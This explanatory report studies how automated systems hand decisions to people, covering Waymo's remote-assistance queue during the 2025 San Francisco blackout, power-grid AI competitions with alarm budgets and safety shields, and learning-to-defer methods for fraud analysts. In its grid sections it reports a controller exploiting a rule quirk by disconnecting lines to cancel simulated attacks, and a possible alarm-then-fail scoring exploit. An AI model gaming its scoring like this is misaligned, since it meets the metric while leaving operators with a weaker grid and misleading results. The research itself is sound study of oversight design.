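On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars could do this alone, but some sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go and waited in the road until somebody answered. Hundreds of driverless taxis in the city relied on the same small group of people for help.

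Waymo calls these people Remote Assistance agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car's software can use or reject their answers. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the blackout, says the company adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts.

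### Fifty-five minutes

In January 2026 the company answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses its passenger service. Waymo (2026) said that its cars met the first dark signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and the answers slowed. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

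Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. The filing counts each stop separately, even when the same car stopped several times. The city's county transportation authority, SFCTA, instead describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure.

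Some of these stops had causes other than dark signals. The CPUC counts stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary, and the total may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, about 64, someone had to come and move it.

If every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours. The true figure is higher, but at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

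### Emergency crews on hold

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases of Waymo cars obstructing the fire department. At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the substation where the power cut began had to move a car to make room for other crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. A third car blocked Grant Avenue while a fire department unit was trying to reach a burning building. The city had already told driverless-car companies twice to avoid that area. A dispatcher called Waymo about the car at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

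Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, but they could not get through to tell the company. Waymo had had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, when five calls to the same hotline took 38 minutes without an effective response. The company dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

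SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, including one that delayed a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The agency warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

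Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. After a suspension, a car returning to its depot may still have to cross several junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### Why the queue formed

Asking a human operator was a sensible rule for a single car, because an answer usually came promptly and a mistake at a junction could kill someone. A company can also employ enough operators to answer these questions, as long as the cars become unsure at different times and for unrelated reasons.

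Suppose 829 cars share 70 agents, and each car needs an agent 5% of the time. On average, 41 cars need help at once, and the chance that more than 70 do is about one in 100,000. If a blackout raises the 5% to 30%, the average rises to 249, and most of those cars have to wait. Records from ordinary days would not reveal this danger, because on those days the cars need help for unrelated reasons.

As in an alarm flood, each question adds to everyone else's wait, and a threshold set for one car leaves out this cost.

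A standard result about queues, the response-time law, shows how quickly the wait can grow. Let N be the number of cars, Z the average time a car drives between receiving one answer and asking its next question, and R the time from question to answer. Each car repeats a cycle of length R + Z, so together the cars ask N/(R + Z) questions a minute. Once the queue has settled, the agents answer questions at the same rate, X. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

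R = N/X - Z

If 70 agents serve 829 cars and spend 30 seconds on each question, they can answer at most 140 questions a minute. Waymo had 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The other inputs are invented, including the assumption that all 829 cars are on the road at once and no other cars need the agents.

| Driving time between questions | Time to get an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
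|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 49 |
| 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 129 |
| 4 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 269 |
| 2 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 549 |

*An illustration with 829 cars and 70 agents. It ignores short queues that form when questions happen to arrive together.*

When each car asks a question every eight minutes, the agents keep up and no queue forms. They fall behind once the gap between questions drops below about 5.4 minutes, and each further minute cut from the gap adds a minute to the wait. At a two-minute gap, two-thirds of the cars are standing still. If the gap suddenly fell to two minutes, the queue would reach 95% of its full length in about six minutes. Waymo would need 166 agents to prevent that queue.

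Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day. If they had requested help at every one, the requests would have averaged only about 11 a minute between noon and 11 pm, and 70 agents could easily have answered them at 30 seconds each. So the actual requests probably came in a sharp peak, took much longer to answer, or reached agents who were busy with other cities.

### One answer for many cars

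Philip Koopman, who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. This might have cut much of the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. But if a queue can build in six minutes, an alert based on requests leaves little time to prevent it. The number of dark signals would have given an earlier warning, because the cars had been detecting them since noon. Waymo's staff, like Knight Capital's, also need a rule for when to stop, such as refusing new rides as soon as the alert sounds.

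The company can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This is probably the most useful of the changes because it deals with the requests' shared cause, so one person marking a district replaces thousands of requests. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 500 is dead, and that a car fails to see a working light at one junction in 1,000, perhaps because a lorry is in the way. When the car sees no light, the signal is dead only about two times in three, so asking makes sense. If half the signals in a district are out, the signal is dead 99.9% of the time that the car sees no light. The car can then stop asking without changing its threshold for asking.

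One objection is that a car that asks for help less often takes more of the risk itself. Waymo's record does not settle this. KQED reports that the company told the March hearing its cars had crossed 7,000 dark junctions without incident, but the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as one in about 2,300 crossings. A human agent had also approved some of those crossings beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars would do alone.

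The objection is weak when the car only needs to confirm that the signal is dead, since the regional mark settles that. It is stronger when the car can't tell whether the way is clear. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop would be following the wrong rule. Waymo could have cars stop asking whether a signal is dead but still ask whether the way is clear, which would leave the agents time for the cases where they are most useful. The mark also has to expire promptly when the power returns, or a car that fails to see a working red light will be too likely to treat the signal as dead.

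Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a form of triage, which ranks problems by urgency. Triage can move an ambulance's problem to the front of the queue without delaying everyone else much, though it does not shorten the queue. In the example with a wait of 3.9 minutes, if one question in 20 is urgent and agents answer those at once, the others wait about 4.1 minutes. Urgent cases are hard to find because a stopped car may not detect that it is holding up an ambulance two streets away, so triage works only if somebody answers the hotline.

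Extra staff would help too. A Waymo manager said at the hearing that the company can add agents as demand rises, but a colleague could not say how many people it had added for surges. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. An earthquake might both stop the cars and keep local staff from reaching work, which is one argument for having agents in several places.

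None of these measures covers what a car should do if no answer comes. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of stopped cars can block traffic across a city. With a time limit on waiting, like those the Electric Elves used, a car could pull over to the kerb after a minute or two if it can do so safely.

### What regulators have decided

Waymo argued to the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making. It also opposed any fixed response time for customer support, saying that staffing needs change as fleets grow and the cars improve. San Francisco, by contrast, asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the city, and public data on stops.

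The CPUC has so far not addressed most of these issues. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that its staff approved a large expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled its objections out of scope because another agency oversees road safety. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers topics such as permits, airports and new vehicle designs, but not power cuts or remote staffing.

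California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has done more. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that set training standards for remote staff and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or area of operation. When local officials close off an emergency zone, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over separate incidents (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

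Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the person who answers must know the car's situation. This rule addresses the 53-minute call. But the limit applies to calls from people, so a company could meet it with a separate phone team while its cars still waited several minutes for responses to their own requests.

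The DMV's new reporting rule has a similar gap. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization" and state whether several of their cars were stuck at once, which should help regulators spot a common cause. But the term covers only cars in a traffic lane that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. Of the 1,593 stops in the blackout, at most about 64 would qualify. A car that blocked a junction for ten minutes while waiting for an answer, then drove on, would not be reported. The CPUC's two-minute measure would include it, but San Francisco cannot see those reports because Waymo claims they are confidential.

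### A quick answer that was wrong

Shorter queues do little good if the human agents answer wrongly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one such case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped, as the law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a human agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

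The board had not determined the probable cause when it published the report, but the case casts doubt on a safeguard the industry relies on. Seven companies told Senator Edward Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None would disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't work out an error rate. Markey has asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate and is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

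Markey's report also criticises Waymo for basing half its agents overseas, where they need only a local driving licence. Knowledge of American road rules may well matter, but the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan. Working from abroad adds about a tenth of a second of signal delay, which is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

A car could guard against such errors by treating the agent's answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose the car estimates an 80% chance that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If the agent answers "No", the chance is still about 17%, which is far too high to justify driving past children to save a minute. The car could wait for a second agent to check the answer or for the stop arms to fold away. Waymo could apply this stricter test only to answers that would make a car less careful, and let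 it obey "stop" at once.

Waymo had told regulators that by November 2025 it had updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate. In the Austin case, at least, the car had stopped before it asked for help, so better software for recognising buses may not be enough without better answers from the agents.

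## A grid agent with a limited number of alarms

Waymo's cars had no limit on how often they could ask for help, and during the blackout their requests overwhelmed the people who answered them. A 2021 competition for software agents that run power grids gave each agent a limited attention budget, so an agent that raised too many false alarms would have none left for a real one when its grid was about to fail.

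The French grid operator RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) series in 2019 (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Earlier rounds tested how well agents kept a simulated grid running. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 round, which had 100 participants. RTE and its partners expected human operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, so they wanted an assistant that could warn operators when its plan was likely to fail.

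### The simulated grid

The organisers used about a third of a standard 118-substation test network. Each agent ran this grid for 24 separate weeks and could act every five minutes. It could disconnect a line, reconnect one or rearrange the connections inside a substation, all of which reroute power at little cost. It could also change the output of power stations or hold back wind and solar power, but these actions cost more. The agent had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from and could try them in a simulator first.

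A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. If any customers lost power, the week ended and counted as a blackout. The organisers wrote an "opponent", a program that imitated faults and sabotage. About once a day, at random times, it disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often.

### Three alarms and a slow refill

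An alarm meant that the agent had little confidence in its own actions and expected trouble in one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention budget, which refilled by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. With a full budget, an agent could send three alarms in a row and then had to wait 16 hours for the next. This refill rate allowed about a hundredth as many alarms as industrial standards allow for ordinary alarms, but the operator was expected to stop and study the grid after each one.

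The organisers decided that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes for such a study. An alarm counted if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and it scored highest at 35 minutes. An alarm that named the wrong area lost a third of the points. An agent earned 100 points for avoiding a blackout all week and lost 200 for a blackout without a valid alarm. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

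Suppose an agent sends an alarm 40 minutes before a blackout, five minutes earlier than the ideal, and names the wrong area. The formula printed in the paper gives:

100 × (1 - 5/25) × 0.67 ≈ 54

But the paper's own table of results gives 64 for this case, which fits a formula with a squared term:

100 × (1 - (5/25)²) × 0.67 ≈ 64

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, part of the simulator, also squares the timing error. The competition therefore almost certainly used the squared version, which penalizes small errors less.

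| Time from alarm to blackout | Right area | Wrong area | Wrong area, by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | -200 | -200 | 0 |
| 15 minutes | 36 | 24 | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 64 | 43 | 27 |
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 40 minutes | 96 | 64 | 54 |
| 45 minutes | 84 | 56 | 40 |
| 60 minutes | -200 | -200 | 0 |

*The first two columns of scores use the squared term. The wrong-area scores from 15 to 45 minutes all appear in the competition's results.*

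The timing score is zero at exactly 10 or 60 minutes, and RTE's code treats an alarm at either time as no warning. Raising an alarm five minutes later can therefore lower an agent's score by more than 200 points.

### How the two best agents spent their alarms

The winner (xd_silly) and the runner-up (SupremaciaChina) each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4.

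| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Actions on the grid per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |

*Figures from Marot and colleagues.*

The winner used a neural network to predict how its actions would change the flows, and searched for sequences of up to four actions. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve the overload. The runner-up picked actions one at a time from a list of effective ones and was quicker to raise an alarm when it detected an overload. It also had a model trained to estimate how appropriate an alarm was, and could raise one when the estimate passed 70%.

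The difference mattered in one of the January weeks. The runner-up used its last alarm 75 minutes before its grid failed, which was too early to count. It then made a long series of changes that did not save the grid. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and almost finished the week. When its grid failed, it still had an alarm left and sent it 20 minutes before the failure.

The budget changes the threshold rule because the downside of raising an alarm depends on how many alarms remain. The downside is very small with a full budget, but an alarm raised with 1 unit left leaves the agent unable to warn anyone for 16 hours. The winner failed about once in every 16.5 days of simulated operation, so an average 16-hour period had about a 4% chance of containing a blackout. By this rough measure, the winner should have used its last alarm only if the chance of a blackout within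 the hour was above 4%. The right threshold is probably higher during an attack, since another blackout threat may follow soon after a false alarm.

Six of the seven blackouts without a valid warning had an alarm exactly 10 minutes ahead, one step too late to count. Marot and colleagues say that late alarms often followed an attack on an important high-voltage line. The agents detected the danger only after losing the line.

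They were also bad at locating the problem. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid warnings named the right area and no other, whereas picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times. Some of the good timing was also luck. In two of the weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at about the right moment mainly because they then ran out of budget. An operator who trusted these alarms would have known roughly when to look but would often have started in the wrong area.

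### Why better agents are harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also tested a simple alarm rule on two other agents. The rule sent an alarm whenever at least one line was out of service and another was overloaded. One agent never did anything to the grid, and the other simulated many possible remedies and applied the best. Neither completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so each had 24 blackouts to predict.

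| Alarm rule | Agent that did nothing | Agent that took corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus a simulation of losing each attackable line | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

*Blackouts that each rule predicted with a valid alarm.*

The simple rule worked better for the agent that did nothing. For that agent, an outage and an overload together meant a blackout was almost certain. The active agent often fixed the overload, so many of its alarms were unnecessary and used up the limited number it had. The blackouts it did not prevent also had more complicated causes, which the rule could not detect.

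Suppose the rule's warning sign appears ten times, and each time the grid would fail if nobody acted. An agent that fixes eight of the problems makes eight of the alarms false. To warn of only the other two, it has to identify the problems it can't fix, which it can't do from the overload alone. This resembles Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people with the hardest cases. The improved rule simulated future line losses but still didn't account for the agent's remedies, which may be why it helped the active agent less.

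### What the competition did not test

No human operator took part, and the alarms had no effect on the simulation. The scores therefore measure how well an agent predicted its own failure, but not whether a person with 35 minutes' notice could have prevented the blackout. This means they don't provide an estimate of h, the operator's chance of getting the decision right in the threshold rule.

The attention budget is also only a model. It deducts 1 unit for every alarm, useful or not, although Marot and colleagues argue that relevant warnings build trust and irrelevant ones damage it. It refills at the same rate regardless of the time of day or whether there is a storm. The competition's numbers were design choices, but a company could set a similar budget from measurements of its own operators.

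The sample was also small. Five valid warnings in 8 blackouts is compatible with a true rate between about 25% and 90%, so the winner's lead of one warning means very little. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

A perfect warning scored the same 100 points as survival, so an agent could in theory have gained by sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail on schedule. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior and found no sign of it. The strategy wasn't worthwhile because a blackout would have hurt the other 70% of the agent's score.

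### Alerts before the line is lost

In 2023 RTE and the Île-de-France region ran another competition, on the full grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. Instead of alarms, the agents sent alerts, which named a line and warned that the agent might not be able to cope if that line failed. The agent had to send an alert before the opponent attacked, which addresses the late alarms of 2021. An operator could then strengthen the grid while every line was still working.

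RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives default rewards for training such an agent. They apply after each attack:

| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sent an alert | -1 | +2 |
| Agent sent no alert | +1 | -10 |

Let f be the probability of a blackout after the attack. An alert is worth 2f - (1 - f), or 3f - 1, on average. Silence is worth (1 - f) - 10f, or 1 - 11f. The alert is better when:

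f > 1/7

The escalation threshold is therefore about 86%, so the agent should send an alert unless it is at least that sure it can keep the grid running. But alerts about lines that the opponent never attacks don't affect these rewards. An agent could keep alerts active on a dozen lines without penalty, even though a real operator would have to read them all.

The energy software company Artelys won the competition. Its own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), gives the scores of the top three entries. Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts, against 48.97 for the runner-up and 46.55 for the third entry. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid and much better at using renewable power. The totals fit a weight of 25% for alerts, so Artelys' 12-point lead over the runner-up on alerts added three points to its overall score, more than its winning margin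 of less than one point.

### From competitions to control rooms

RTE and the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT are now partners in AI4REALNET, a €4 million EU project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a presentation by the project's coordinator, describes an open-source assistant that suggests actions to operators and is meant to predict when its own agents will fail. The partners planned to combine its parts in a test installation on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. One purpose of the software is to let researchers study how people work with such assistants.

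Those studies could also improve on the fixed 35 minutes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will trip at 15:00 and changing a power station's output takes 15 minutes, the operator has to decide by 14:45. If she needs 20 minutes to study the problem, the agent should warn her by 14:25. If she could solve it by switching a line, which takes a minute, the agent could wait until 14:39.

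The project's 2026 challenge used the larger grid again but dropped alerts from the score, which counted only operation and the use of renewable power. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report that their controller completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks. The best agents in 2021 survived two-thirds of their test weeks, though the grids and attacks differed too much for a direct comparison.

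Part of this success came from a quirk in the rules. The opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller kept one line disconnected in each region when it could. Over 764 practice weeks, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, a disconnected line would not stop a storm from damaging others, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity. Without the trick, the controller still completed 679 of the 764 weeks, compared with 706 with it.

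Predicting trouble hours ahead remained difficult. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to judge which of several actions would help the grid survive a line loss 3 to 17 hours later. Given one action that led to survival and one that did not, the models ranked them correctly 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models may do better, but an agent that relied on these would have little basis for an early alarm.

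### Hard safety checks

A safety shield can also block an agent's dangerous actions before they reach the grid. The shield is a separate program that simulates each action the agent proposes and rejects any that would break a fixed limit. Like the external limits that Knight Capital's router lacked, it works even when the agent is confident in a wrong action.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield that checks each action one step ahead. If an action would load any line above 98% of its limit, the shield replaces it with doing nothing. On a small grid with a forced line outage, an agent lasted an average of about 50 of 200 steps without a shield and 158 with one, but the shield blocked about 24 actions per run. An agent that chose among broader plans, with the same kind of shield, lasted all 200 steps,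 and the shield almost never blocked its actions.

The results on the 2021 competition grid are much less informative because every version, including the one with no shield, survived all 200 steps. Since 200 steps is less than 17 hours, the test was probably too easy to show whether the shield helped.

Looking further ahead seems to help. When a line is overloaded, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller simulates up to 40 minutes ahead and can switch to an action that keeps the grid running longer. Without this check, it completed 688 of the 764 practice weeks instead of 706. The controller also uses a published optimisation program that completed only 70 weeks on its own. Removing that program cut the controller's total to 631, so software that is unsafe alone can be valuable when something else checks its proposals.

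Some newer agents estimate the risk instead of simulating every option. *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) describes an agent that acts only when the load on the most heavily loaded line passes a set level. A neural network then predicts the overload that would follow each possible action and keeps the most promising. On a grid with 36 substations, the agent achieved 94.6% of the reward of an exhaustive one-step search in about a two-hundredth of the time. But its predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, so they do not replace a hard check.

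A shield doesn't replace escalation either. It can reject a bad action but may have no good one to offer, and if a line is already overloaded, doing nothing may also end in a blackout. It also can't predict an attack that its simulation leaves out. A useful way to combine the two would be for the agent to call the operator after the shield rejects several of its plans in a row, since that suggests the agent is struggling.

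### Who decides now

Relays and automatic load-shedding schemes act within seconds, but human operators still make the other decisions in grid control rooms. Mussi and colleagues describe engineers who look for remedies by hand and check them in simulations, with little automated help.

Most current uses of AI support these decisions without making them. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why, which is one reason they have not used AI more widely. TenneT has worked with Artelys on a tool that plans substation connections a day ahead. The German research institute Fraunhofer has built a control-room assistant, GridCompanion, that simplifies analysis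 without interfering with grid operations, according to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026).

The US Energy Department is also funding tools to support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, finds that designers increasingly pair language models with conventional grid software that does the calculations. One system it covers, GAIA, evaluates safety but leaves the final decision to human dispatchers.

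Requiring approval for every action would be manageable on an ordinary day. The 2021 winner took 23.5 actions a week, and at 35 minutes each, an operator could study them all in about 14 hours. But an overloaded line in that simulation tripped after 15 minutes, before she could finish studying one action. She would have to approve responses to sudden line losses in advance, and she could use alerts like those of 2023 to decide which ones to prepare first.

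## Fraud and security alerts: learning which cases to send to analysts

The grid agents in the 2021 competition raised an alarm when they predicted they would fail, whether or not an operator was likely to do better. Banks and security teams can also consider how well a human would do, because their analysts decide thousands of similar cases and the results are recorded. A method called learning to defer uses such records to train a model together with a rule for choosing which cases to send to a human.

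*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the method. A model either decides a case or passes it to a person, who may have information that the model lacks. Earlier methods penalized the model by a fixed amount for each case it passed on, while this one penalizes it for the person's errors. The paper proves that the two methods are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who is never wrong. Chow's rule therefore suits an operator whose skill doesn't vary from case to case.

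They give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide those cases itself, even though it is uncertain.

### Comparing the model with the analyst

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a single loss. Let x be what the model knows about a case, y the true answer, f(x) the model's answer and m the analyst's. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is:

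L = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is therefore the share of cases that end in an error, whoever made it. To minimise it, the system should defer when:

P(analyst is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

This is the threshold rule from the start of the report with no penalty for asking or waiting, except that h, the human's chance of being right, now varies by case.

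Suppose a bank's old rule sends an application for a new account to an analyst whenever the model is less than 80% sure.

| Application | Model is right | Analyst is right | Old rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicant with a long credit history | 97% | 90% | Model | Model |
| Applicant who has just moved to the country | 62% | 88% | Analyst | Analyst |
| False identity built from real people's data | 65% | 55% | Analyst | Model |
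| Small business in a trade the analyst knows | 85% | 96% | Model | Analyst |

*Who decides under each rule. The probabilities are invented.*

If the four kinds are equally common, the old rule gets 81% of applications right and learning to defer gets 87% right. The analyst's workload is the same, because both rules send her half the applications.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

Training changes a model's internal numbers in small steps, each meant to reduce the loss. But a loss that counts errors usually stays the same after a small change and then jumps when an answer flips, so it rarely shows which change would reduce it. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

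Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a score, and a standard formula converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The surrogate loss on one case is:

-log(share of the true answer) - 1{m = y} × log(share of "defer")

The first term raises the share of the true answer, and the second raises the share of "defer", but only on cases that the analyst got right. At the minimum, each answer's share is its probability divided by 1 + h, and the share of "defer" is h divided by 1 + h, where h is the probability that the analyst is right. The divisor is the same, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when the analyst is more likely than the model to be right.

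For example, if an application has a 70% chance of being fraudulent and the analyst has a 90% chance of judging it correctly, the shares are 37% for "fraud", 16% for "honest" and 47% for "defer", so the system defers. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, so a real system will only approximate it.

A simpler approach is to train one model to decide cases and another to predict whether the analyst will be right, then compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the first model is too simple to fit every case. In their example, the expert is perfect on a large group of cases that the model cannot learn. A model trained alone on all the cases does badly on both that group and the rest. Training the model and the deferral rule together avoids this, because the first group can go to the expert and the model can do well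 on the rest.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, reject joint training for the same reason. A model that has learned to ignore the cases meant for people will do badly on them if nobody is available. This seems the stronger argument for infrastructure, since an emergency may leave analysts too busy to review their usual cases. Training the model separately gives up some accuracy on ordinary days, but the model can cope better alone.

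### Dividing bank-fraud cases among analysts

Most of this team works at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Banks rarely publish their analysts' decisions, so the team built a synthetic dataset, described in *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). The dataset contains a million bank-account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, and the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. A formula sets each analyst's chance of error based on the application's details and, for many analysts, a fraud model's score. Some analysts follow that score closely, some rely on only a few details, and some are especially likely to refuse honest older applicants.

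Each analyst can handle a limited number of cases in a batch, and in some tests half the analysts are absent. The researchers weighted a missed fraud about 19 times as heavily as refusing an honest applicant. The fraud model alone had a loss of 918 on this measure.

The simplest method that used the analysts refused the most suspicious 5% of applications automatically, gave the next most suspicious to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. This reduced the loss to between 746 and 768. Two other, more elaborate methods predicted each analyst's errors and chose who should get each case. Their losses were between 765 and 790, and the simple method beat both in every test with the full mix of analysts. Alves and colleagues suspect that the records contained too few frauds to show which analysts were good at catching them.

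Predicting errors worked better when the analysts were easier to predict. In one test with only analysts who followed the fraud score closely, planning each batch as a whole reduced the loss from 815 to 783. It also made refusals somewhat fairer in the tests with the full mix of analysts. When analysts could take half the cases, the age group with more wrongful refusals was wrongly refused at about 2.8 times the other group's rate, compared with 3.4 times under the simple method.

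The 2024 method, DeCCaF, is designed to make better use of limited records. A fraud model first flags suspicious applications, and DeCCaF assigns each one to one of nine simulated analysts or to a second model. It learns from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, with only one analyst's decision on each case. It builds one model for the whole team, with the analyst's identity as an input, rather than a separate model for each analyst, so what it learns from one person's mistakes can improve its predictions for the others. It also gives more serious mistakes more weight in training.

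A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, within each person's limit. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. A method that assigns the cases in order gives the first to Ana and leaves Ben with the second, for an average of 77.5%. Giving Ben the first case and Ana the second raises the average to 90%. Assigning cases one at a time doesn't account for the fact that the best person for one case may be more useful on another.

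| Who decides the flagged applications | Fraud model flags 5% of honest applicants | Fraud model flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the bank refuses them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The second model alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Assignment using a separate model of each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

*Average cost per 100 flagged applications, from the 2024 paper by Alves and colleagues. A missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongful refusal costs 0.057.*

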